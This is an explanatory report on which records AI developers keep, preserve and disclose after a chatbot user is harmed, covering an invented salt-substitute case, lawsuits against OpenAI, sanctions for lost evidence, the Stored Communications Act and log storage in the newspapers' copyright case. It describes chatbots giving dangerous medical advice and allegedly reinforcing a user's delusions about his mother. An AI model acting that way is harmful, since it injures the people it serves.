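# When only the AI developer holds the records: what should be preserved and disclosed after a user is harmed

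## What a harmed user has to prove, and which records show it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to an injury, the developer, meaning the company that builds and runs the system, usually holds most of the evidence. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on servers that their developers control, as do the filters that scan conversations for signs of danger. The harmed user sees little beyond the chat window. In this report, "harmed user" also includes relatives who sue after a death and third parties hurt by something a user did. Court procedure, product-safety law and, more recently, statutes written for AI determine which records the developer has to keep and who can see them.

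In an invented case, Carol Whitmer, a 61-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio, takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that makes the body hold on to potassium. In March she mentions the drug to a chatbot while asking about a dry cough. In April, in a new conversation, she asks how to cut down on salt. The chatbot suggests a salt substitute made of potassium chloride and tells her she can use it freely. It gives no warning and does not ask about her medicines. On May 20 she collapses at work with a dangerously high level of potassium in her blood, and her heart stops in the ambulance. She goes home on June 3 with lasting damage to her memory. That evening she deletes the April conversation because she cannot bear to look at it.

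Real complaints describe stranger conversations than hers. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers a complaint by a man named Winters. He alleges that ChatGPT urged him to stay "recliner-bound" and that he had a massive pulmonary embolism hours after one such exchange, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleges that the chatbot recommended mixing Xanax and kratom. OpenAI denies wrongdoing in the Nelson case. It says the model involved is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*.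 In the suit covered by Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a woman's parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication.

### The elements of the claim

Whitmer has to prove that the chatbot was defective or its developer careless, that she suffered harm, and that the defect or carelessness caused the harm. Lawyers usually plead the first element in more than one way. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, alleges defective design and failure to warn as both strict product liability and negligence. Strict liability requires proof that the product was defective, however careful its maker was, while negligence requires proof that the maker did not take reasonable care. Whitmer could argue a design defect largely from what the chatbot wrote and what a safer one would have written. To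 prove carelessness, she needs the developer's files, because carelessness depends on what the developer knew and when.

Harm is easy to prove because her hospital has documented it. Causation is harder because she has to show that the fault led to the answer, that the answer led her to buy the salt substitute, and that the potassium in it caused her cardiac arrest.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how a harmed user can have proof of the injury but not of what the chatbot said. A 60-year-old man replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and arrived at the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, against a normal maximum of 7.3. His doctors had no conversation log, so they could not establish what the chatbot had told him, and they could only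 infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, it also suggested bromide, noting that context matters but giving no specific health warning. This suggests that he may have received a similar answer, but the doctors conceded that each response depends on earlier inputs, so their test could not recover the answer he had read.

The table sets out the records that would fill such gaps in Whitmer's case.

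| Record | What it contains | What it could show for Whitmer | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Time-stamped inputs and outputs, including the system's calls to tools such as web search | What the chatbot advised, and whether her March message about lisinopril formed part of the April input | She can export the visible conversation while it exists; the developer holds the rest |
| Model version | The exact model weights (the numbers learned in training), system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), settings and serving software behind an answer | Whether that system tended to overlook drug interactions, if an expert can run it again | Developer |
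| Safety-system output | Scores, flags, blocks and human reviews from the developer's safeguards | Whether a safeguard detected a medical risk, and what the developer then did | Developer |
| Internal documents | Test results, launch decisions, earlier complaints | Whether the developer knew of the fault and released the model anyway | Developer |
| Personal records | Hospital notes, prescriptions, shopping receipts | Her injury, and the link from potassium to cardiac arrest | Whitmer, her hospital and her pharmacy |

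### What a user can download

A ChatGPT user can request a ZIP file of chat history and "other relevant account data", according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The file can take seven days to arrive, and OpenAI does not list safety scores or the exact model version as part of it. Users in Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces cannot run the export themselves. Anthropic lets individual Claude users export user information and chat history. Even if an exported file names the model, that name does not identify the system prompt and settings in force on a given day.

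An export also includes only what still exists. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A temporary chat that the user does not save is not in their history, but OpenAI may keep a copy, possibly the only one, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

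Safety records can last much longer. Anthropic also deletes chats from its back-end storage within 30 days of a user deleting them, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. But if its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Bad advice on an innocent question may be the kind of harm least likely to leave a safety record. A rule like this would probably not help Whitmer, because a question about cutting down on salt does not look like a policy violation.

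### Proof, pleading and discovery

As the claimant, Whitmer carries the burden of proof. The usual standard in American civil cases is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means she has to persuade the judge or jury that her claims are more likely true than not, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. When the developer holds most of the evidence, a gap in the record generally hurts her even if she did not cause it.

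Courts can sometimes relax the burden of proof. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a claimant may not need direct evidence where the defendant is better placed to explain what happened, as Cen, Ismael and Zheng note in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. The doctrine probably wouldn't help Whitmer much, because it suits accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, like a barrel falling out of a warehouse window, and chatbots can give wrong answers even when their developers have been careful.

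A harmed user's complaint must state enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the developer can ask the judge to dismiss it before handing over any documents. If the complaint survives, the case moves on to discovery, where each side must give the other relevant evidence. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, that evidence must also be proportional to the needs of the case. The legal scholar Mullenix, whom Cen and colleagues cite, warns that although this limit can stop a rich opponent from outspending a poor one, it can also give a rich defendant an excuse to call its own records too expensive to produce.

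These rules can require a claimant to have facts before she gets discovery, even though those facts are in files she can obtain only through discovery. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" and find the same problem within discovery, where a developer can resist a request as unsubstantiated and the claimant cannot substantiate it without the records.

How much this circular problem hinders a plaintiff depends on the claim. With the April conversation and her hospital notes, Whitmer could plead failure to warn in some detail. She could not honestly plead that the developer's tests had shown the model missing drug interactions, because she doesn't know whether such tests exist. Without the conversation, she has only her memory, which the injury damaged. Issacharoff and Miller, two other scholars in the same survey, suggest making defendants disclose key facts before they can seek a dismissal.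 This would give plaintiffs those facts early enough to break the circle, but it would also require some disclosure in weak cases, and courts limit discovery partly to prevent such "fishing expeditions."

### When deletion has to stop

Discovery can produce only evidence that still exists, so the law also requires parties to preserve evidence earlier. A party must keep evidence unaltered once it knows or should know that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit that has begun or is reasonably foreseeable. The duty can begin long before anyone files suit. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC*, a 2022 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, a former employee argued that her duty began in July 2020, when she hired her lawyer to bring the suit. The judge ruled that it began in May 2018, when she was already collecting messages to use against the company.

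The claimant in that case had deleted evidence, and the duty applies to Whitmer too. If she was already thinking of suing on June 3, her deletion could count against her.

The developer's duty to preserve records depends on notice. Allman (2017), in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, quotes a court that required more than "an equivocal statement of discontent". A lawyer's letter would plainly meet that standard, but a user giving an answer a thumbs-down would hardly be enough. The case is harder when the developer's own safety system has flagged a conversation in which a user describes an overdose, because someone at the company may then know that a serious injury is likely even though nobody has complained. Once the duty begins, the developer has to suspend routine deletion of relevant material, a step known as a litigation hold.

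If chats are deleted after 30 days, the duty to preserve them may begin too late. On the blog Subject to Inquiry, lawyers at the firm McGuireWoods call the window between the start of the duty and irreversible loss "dangerously narrow". They are advising companies that use AI tools, and they partly discuss whether such a company controls the data at all. A developer that stores the chats on its own systems would struggle to argue that it doesn't control them.

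If Whitmer's chatbot follows the same schedule, the developer erases the April conversation by July 3. When her lawyer's letter arrives on July 14, the developer has breached no duty unless something else had already put it on notice. If the letter instead arrives on June 20 and the developer still deletes the conversation, she may have a case of spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve.

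### Sanctions under Rule 37(e)

In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronically stored information. State courts have their own rules, and the Lines, Nelson and epilepsy suits are all in California state courts. Whitmer's suit could well end up in federal court because Whitmer is an Ohioan suing an out-of-state company.

The judge would first ask whether the developer should have preserved the chat because it anticipated a lawsuit, whether it lost the chat by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and whether more discovery could restore or replace it. If a backup turns up, or if the developer lost the chat despite taking reasonable steps, Whitmer would have no remedy under Rule 37(e).

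If she meets that threshold, the remedy depends on what else she can show. If the judge finds prejudice, meaning that the loss of evidence damaged her case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. In examples Allman collects, courts have barred testimony about a missing stretch of video, awarded legal fees, and let the jury hear that evidence had gone missing. Because it is hard to prove prejudice from evidence that no longer exists, courts have accepted "plausible, concrete suggestions" of what it might have contained, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained.

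The harshest sanctions are a presumption that the lost information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, an instruction that the jury may or must presume so, and a judgment that ends the case. To impose any of these, the judge must find that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the evidence. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that neither negligence nor knowing conduct alone is enough, though a claimant need only show that the intent is more likely than not. A developer that forgot to switch off automatic deletion was careless, and Whitmer could not get the presumption on that finding alone.

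The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably had something to hide, while people who lose it by accident may not have. That seems right as an inference about what the missing chat contained, but it does little to help Whitmer, who lacks the evidence either way. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit also kept its older negligence standard for evidence that is not electronic, so a company there can face a harsher sanction for carelessly shredding a paper file than for carelessly erasing a chat log. Nearly everything in Whitmer's table that the developer holds is electronic.

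Judges have not applied the rule consistently. By 2017 Allman had counted more than 60 decisions that ignored it. The Arizona judge, who chaired the federal committee on civil rules when it wrote the 2015 text, complained in 2022 that some lawyers and judges still did not know about the change.

### Never made, deleted or withheld

Hoffer sued police officers over his arrest. One of them testified that each firing of his taser produces a video and that the first of two videos "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log recorded only one firing during the arrest. The trial judge was not convinced that a first video had ever existed and refused to instruct the jury that it could hold its absence against the officers. The appeal judges upheld that refusal.

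A claimant against an AI developer can face the same problem. Whitmer asks for the system prompt behind her April answer and receives nothing. The developer may never have recorded which prompt was in force, may have deleted the record, or may have it and refuse to hand it over. She cannot tell which, and the law treats each case differently.

If the developer never made the record, Rule 37(e) does not help the user, because it covers only lost information. She would need a law that required the developer to make the record. If the developer deleted it, her remedy depends on when the duty to preserve it began and why the developer deleted it. If the developer is withholding it, she can ask the judge to order disclosure, and the two sides will then argue over relevance, cost, trade secrets and other users' privacy. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that fails to disclose information it owed the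 other side may not use it at trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona observed that this is no penalty when the information would have hurt the party hiding it, which is why a judge may also tell the jury what that party did or order it to pay expenses.

OpenAI's statement in the Nelson case that the model is "no longer available" leaves the same uncertainty. A developer that withdraws a model from the public can keep its weights or erase them, and an expert could run the model again only if the weights were kept. Claimants can ask which the developer did. Allman reports that courts are prepared to order discovery into the steps a party took once it anticipated a lawsuit. So Whitmer's lawyer might start by asking which logs the system writes, how long the developer keeps each one, and when, if ever, it stopped deleting them.

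## Chatbot death lawsuits and the safety flags users never see

Whitmer could have kept a copy of what the chatbot told her, but not of any scores the developer's safeguards gave the conversation, and she would not have known whether such scores existed. Two groups of claimants suing OpenAI started with different evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, found his chats on his devices. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, says OpenAI has refused to hand over the son's complete chats.

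### What the Raines say OpenAI detected

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He was 16 when he died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they say ChatGPT's part in his death would have stayed hidden if they had not searched his devices.

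OpenAI uses classifiers, programs that sort text and images into categories, to look for dangerous content. The Raines allege that these classifiers gave every message and uploaded image a probability score for categories such as self-harm and violence, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of those, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. More than half therefore scored 50% or less, which suggests that the threshold for a flag was fairly low. The number of flagged messages per week allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April.

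Flagged messages were a small share of the total. The Raines say their son's use had reached more than 300 chats a day by April, so if a "chat" means a message, roughly one in a hundred was flagged. Anyone looking at a single day might have missed the rise in flags, which is obvious over four months.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified injuries in photographs their son Adam uploaded in March and on April 4, but that his last upload, a photograph of a noose, scored 0% for self-harm risk. They say OpenAI never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books.

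The Raines present the scores as records from OpenAI's own systems, but they don't explain in the passage with the counts how their lawyers got them. They attribute the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which lets outside programmers use the classifier in their own software, so a family with a copy of the chats could run them through it after a death. Scores obtained that way would show what the classifier could detect, but not that OpenAI's systems produced the same scores at the time or that anybody at the company saw them. The Raines need OpenAI's time-stamped records to prove either. They also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests they don't know whether OpenAI ever ran one.

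### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025. It called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. He also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's summary in *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

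OpenAI also objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. It filed the transcripts under seal, as LexisNexis reported, so the public cannot check either side's account. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. He objected in particular to the argument that the boy had broken ChatGPT's terms of use by talking to it about suicide.

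The 377 flags and the 100 referrals can both be accurate. The referrals help OpenAI rebut the claim of carelessness, because they show that a safeguard took some action. They also help the Raines a little, because a chatbot usually refers someone to a crisis line in response to a sign of danger. The totals don't show the order of events. A jury would want to know what ChatGPT wrote after each flag, and whether it was still referring their son to help in April.

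On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, which they quote, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. If that happened here, most of the 100 referrals could have come early. The court can check when they came because the log survived.

### What a flag can prove

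In a design defect claim, a flag is evidence that OpenAI already had a detector that could have triggered a stronger response, such as ending the chat or alerting a person. In a negligence claim, it helps establish whether the harm was foreseeable, and its date shows how long the company had to act. It could also help establish when the duty to preserve evidence began.

The developer's state of mind matters more now that the Raines have amended their complaint. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that they now accuse the company of "intentional misconduct" instead of the "reckless indifference" alleged in their first complaint. California law also allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant in addition to compensating the victim, only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety,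 which is hard to show if no one at the company was aware of the danger.

The score alone is not enough for this purpose. The Raines would also want records showing where the flag went, whether an employee opened it, and what that employee decided.

The same records can clear a developer. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn is a question of law, but whether it could have known is partly a question of fact, and an account history with no flags would be good evidence for OpenAI.

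### False alarms and missed dangers

The Raines cite OpenAI documentation that puts the accuracy of its moderation tool on self-harm content at up to 99.8%. Suppose this meant that the tool caught 99.8% of dangerous messages and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless ones, and that one message in 10,000 was dangerous. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 2,000, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but false alarms tend to outnumber real ones whenever danger is rare enough. A single flagged message is therefore poor evidence that a company knew a user was in danger.

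Hundreds of flags on one account are much better evidence. At the same error rate, it would take nearly 190,000 harmless messages to produce 377 false alarms. That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is often untrue. A novelist writing about a suicidal character could set off the same false alarm every day for a month. But if the Raines quote their son's messages accurately, an employee who read them would probably have seen quickly that he wasn't writing a novel.

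Classifiers also miss signs of danger. OpenAI acknowledged gaps in which "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. The 0% score for the noose would be an extreme example. A miss like that weakens the claim that OpenAI knew of the danger that night but strengthens the claim that its detector was badly designed.

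Accuracy figures can also depend heavily on the test. The Raines cite OpenAI's August 2025 report on a newer model, GPT-5, which includes comparison scores for GPT-4o, the model their son used. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers sent a single prompt, but 73.5% of the time in longer dialogues. Those figures measure the chatbot's answers, not the classifier's scores, but they are a reason for caution about any percentage that comes from isolated messages.

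An automated score that no employee read is weak proof of actual knowledge. But negligence also depends on what a reasonable company would have found out, and OpenAI's position seems weaker on that question. A company that builds a detector for suicidal messages but assigns nobody to read its results will have trouble arguing that it could not have known. Privacy is a serious counterargument. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted by eWeek, doubts that AI can reliably recognize psychological distress, but also warns that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

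A stalking case in San Francisco avoids part of this problem because the anonymous plaintiff alleges that people at OpenAI did review the account. She says OpenAI's automated system flagged her ex-boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. According to her claims, as described in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), OpenAI upheld the deactivation on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologized to him. She says she later reported him as her stalker, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing.

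OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it was first told about the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The two versions of events are hard to reconcile. The company's appeal records and its copy of her report should show which is right, without any classifier score.

### When the dead user is someone else's son

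Suzanne Adams was 83 when her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. When he noticed a printer in her home blinking as he walked past, ChatGPT allegedly told him the printer was tracking his movements, and suggested that his mother either was knowingly protecting it or had been conditioned to keep it on.

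The estate has seen some of the chats, but it says OpenAI has declined to provide the full history, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI allegedly based its refusal on a separate confidentiality agreement, according to TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025). OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings and was continuing to improve ChatGPT's training.

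Without the full chats, the Adams estate cannot count flags as the Raines did, or even run the messages through a classifier. OpenAI could also object, as it did against the Raines, that the complaint quotes selectively, and the estate has no way to quote anything else. The confidentiality agreement may explain withholding the chats before the lawsuit better than it can justify withholding them during it, since a private contract does not normally keep relevant evidence out of discovery. Judges usually protect confidential material by limiting who may see it.

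Adams's estate also has no right to the account. It belonged to Soelberg, and his estate, which Emily Lyons administers, now stands in his place. Most US states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law on what happens to a person's accounts after death. Under the model text, a company must give the contents of a dead user's messages to the user's executor if the user had consented or a court directs it, but the act gives no such right to the executor of someone the user killed.

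Lyons is also suing OpenAI, so both estates have reason to want the same chats. If she obtains them, she could share them with the Adams estate unless the confidentiality agreement or a court order prevents it.

### The Stored Communications Act

The largest legal obstacle is probably the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986. It bars companies that carry or store electronic messages for the public from knowingly disclosing the contents. There are exceptions for consent and for law enforcement, but none for civil discovery.

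Donovan Estrada, a civil litigator writing in Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), thinks the act likely covers chatbots, although Congress passed it long before they existed. A chatbot service sends prompts and replies over the internet, as a messaging company does, and stores the history, as an online storage company does. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier, Inc.*, a federal court held that the act stopped Facebook and MySpace from handing over users' messages in response to civil subpoenas. Estrada expects courts to treat chat logs the same way, but he found no reported decision that directly addresses whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law center, also argues that the act covers prompts and replies, in an article about when the police need a warrant for them.

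There are two counterarguments. First, Soelberg was writing to OpenAI's own product rather than to another person, and the act allows disclosure with the consent of a message's intended recipient. If OpenAI is the recipient, its consent might be enough. Second, the part of the act that covers storage applies only where the company has no authority to look at the contents for other purposes, and OpenAI scans chats for safety. Both arguments are plausible, but relying on either would be risky for a claimant.

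At least one judge has ordered OpenAI to disclose another user's chats to a civil claimant. In the stalking case, the judge told the company to give the ex-boyfriend's logs to the woman's lawyers by April 17, 2026, Bloomberg Law reports. The order is a weak precedent because the judge issued it within days of the filing, in response to an emergency request about a living person whom the plaintiff described as an immediate danger to her.

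The act may protect safety-system output less than it protects the chats. It bars companies from disclosing "contents" to private parties but lets them disclose other customer records. The time of a flag, the fact that an employee opened it and the date of a suspension look like other records. A self-harm score is less clear, because the act defines contents to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, which arguably covers such a score. The Adams estate might do well to request the dates and review decisions separately, so that a ruling against it on the chats would not also decide that request.

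It could also go through Soelberg's estate. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, a federal court held that the act does not excuse a party from producing messages it controls, even if another company stores them. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid*, another court made a litigant consent to the release of his own stored emails. Estrada reasons that anyone who can log in and export a chat history controls it in this sense. The estate's administrator may not have the password, but the highest court in Massachusetts held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) that a dead user's personal representatives could give the consent the act requires. If other courts agree, the act would not prevent OpenAI from giving the chats to Lyons.

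All this depends on the chats still existing. OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule starts when a user deletes a chat, so conversations that Soelberg left in his account should have remained there after his death. A 2025 preservation order in the newspapers' copyright case may have saved some that he deleted.

### Where the suits stand

The Raine and Adams cases are now part of the same coordinated proceeding in California's state courts. OpenAI supported combining the suits, and the plaintiffs in both cases opposed it. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted coordination for 12 cases (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). He also paused them until the court system assigned a judge to run the proceeding. During the pause, the parties still had to discuss unresolved discovery disputes in good faith, but they could not file discovery motions, so the Adams estate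 could not ask a judge to compel OpenAI to release the chats.

Coordinating the cases may still help claimants later. The plaintiffs who asked for it told the court to expect "terabytes" of electronic evidence, and said their cases involved the same product and even the same version. If OpenAI has to produce its safety records and test results once for all the cases, a family with little money will get the same internal documents as a family with a large law firm, though each family will still need the flags from its own relative's account.

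By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date or ruling on whether the complaints are legally sufficient has been reported. One of the newer plaintiffs, Charbel Habib, lost his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions, a kind of count that a parent can make with access to the chats.

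Lyons's suit for the Soelberg estate is in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause or dismiss it because the Adams case raised similar issues. Courthouse News reported that he refused in April 2026 because he doubted the state case would resolve her claims. Law360's case page, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), lists that ruling as its latest coverage. Lyons can therefore seek discovery in her own case, and Rule 37(e) will apply if OpenAI has lost any of the chats.

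### Whether the 2026 suits have brought out more records

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven families sued OpenAI in April, alleging that the company had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to report her to the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, 30 more people who were present, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*).

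This is more than the public knows about Soelberg's account. A named category is stronger evidence than a score alone, because "planning" describes what the system supposedly found. But the claim is mainly about what employees did after the flag, which the label doesn't show. The families need the reviewers' notes and any messages about whether to call the police. Those notes would help OpenAI if a reviewer saw only vague or fictional violence.

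State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida's filed suit on June 1 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of their claims echo the states' earlier case against Meta. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. LexisNexis reported that OpenAI added more protections for teenagers in the months after the Raines sued. There is little sign so far that the state suits have made new safety scores or review records public. The identical passages suggest that the states are relying more on shared arguments than on the histories of particular accounts.

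States have an advantage over Whitmer because they can demand documents before they sue. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is one such demand, addressed to OpenAI's general counsel in an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. An attorney general can use a subpoena to learn what a company's files contain before deciding what to allege, which avoids the circular problem that private claimants face. But the state may keep what it finds confidential while it investigates, so a family preparing its own complaint could wait a long time to see any of it.

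## ChatGPT logs in the newspapers' copyright case

A copyright case brought by publishers rather than injured users is the largest test so far of what OpenAI can save, search and hand over. The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023. The Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, the media company Ziff Davis and others also sued, and the federal court in Manhattan now handles the suits together. The publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats passages from them, which they call "regurgitation". OpenAI's main defense is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

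Both sides need the chat logs as evidence. The publishers can use conversations in which ChatGPT recites a Times article, while OpenAI can use millions of others, about subjects such as wedding vows and household budgets, to show that people use ChatGPT for other things. The Raines needed the history of one account, but the publishers want to know what happened across tens of billions of conversations. That dispute has made OpenAI describe its log storage in more detail than has yet become public in the injury suits.

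### How OpenAI stores a log

OpenAI first keeps its logs in "30-day tables", which its engineers can search by text. It normally erases the log of a chat if the user deleted it or used the temporary setting. It compresses the other logs and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details such as the date stay searchable. OpenAI (2025) explained in an objection to one of the court's orders that it would have to decompress all of these compressed logs to find every chat that mentions The New York Times. A full search in May 2025 would have covered more than 60 billion records, according to an earlier brief from OpenAI (2025).

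Compression makes a log hard to search but does not destroy it. OpenAI can find one person's conversations when it knows the account, since users can open a year-old chat in seconds. The publishers don't know which accounts they need, so they want to search everyone's chats for sentences from their articles. Compression obstructs that search much more than it would obstruct a family that knows the username and wants only that account's chats.

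Before handing over compressed logs, OpenAI had to retrieve, decompress, process and de-identify them by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), quote a sworn estimate of the de-identification time by Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee. In August 2025 he estimated that 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer working on them a fifth of the time, or three to four days of labor. The lawyers blacked out his dollar figures and his estimate for the whole job, so people outside the case can't tell how heavy the burden was.

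### The order to stop deleting

The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 asking it to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI answered in February that it would keep following its privacy policies, and that keeping every input and output indefinitely was neither proportional nor feasible. OpenAI says The Times never replied and first objected ten months later, but the publishers cite a March 5, 2024 email from The Times.

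In January 2025 the publishers asked for a court order. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats apart or anonymize them. She did not get a clear answer. On May 12 the publishers sent her a letter suggesting that the number of deleted chats was large. The next day, *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on. This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. The order could not bring back anything OpenAI had already erased.

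OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It said it had put certain ChatGPT data in a separate legal-hold database, but that covering every user and product would take months of engineering to rebuild core parts of its data systems. In June, Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews Wang's rulings, said OpenAI had to keep preserving the logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). On October 9, Wang issued an order ending the duty to save newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. A harmed user who deleted a chat that summer should therefore ask whether OpenAI has a copy.

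### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers' first proposed sample, in May 2025, would have included more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI objected that engineering and computing costs rise with every record added. By August the publishers had accepted 20 million as a first step, and they picked the conversations from a list of dates and similar details that OpenAI supplied.

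The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims. At those rates, a sample of 20 million conversations should contain 200 to 1,200 relevant ones, and a sample of 120 million should contain 1,200 to 7,200. A few hundred examples are enough to estimate how often ChatGPT repeats news articles in general, but probably not how often it repeats a particular article.

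Sampling is much less useful to someone like Carol Whitmer. A random sample of 20 million records would include about one in 3,000 of those OpenAI had in May 2025, so it would almost certainly miss the one conversation about her salt substitute.

In October 2025 the publishers demanded all 20 million conversations in the agreed sample. When OpenAI refused, they accused it of breaking its word. OpenAI said it had agreed only to create a sample that the parties could search. It proposed to search for strings of words that matched the publishers' articles, hand over the chats that contained them, and use classifiers to describe the rest without disclosing their text.

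Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on November 7 to produce the whole de-identified sample. She cited music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, in which the company had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge in that case never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for entire conversations. In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) also said that de-identification would take until the end of the month and that releasing the logs sooner would greatly increase the privacy risk.

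Wang stood by her decision. She reasoned that all 20 million conversations were relevant because those with copied passages would support the publishers' claims and the rest would bear on OpenAI's defense. She also wondered why OpenAI had paid to de-identify the entire sample if it never meant to hand it over. OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies conversations before analyzing their content.

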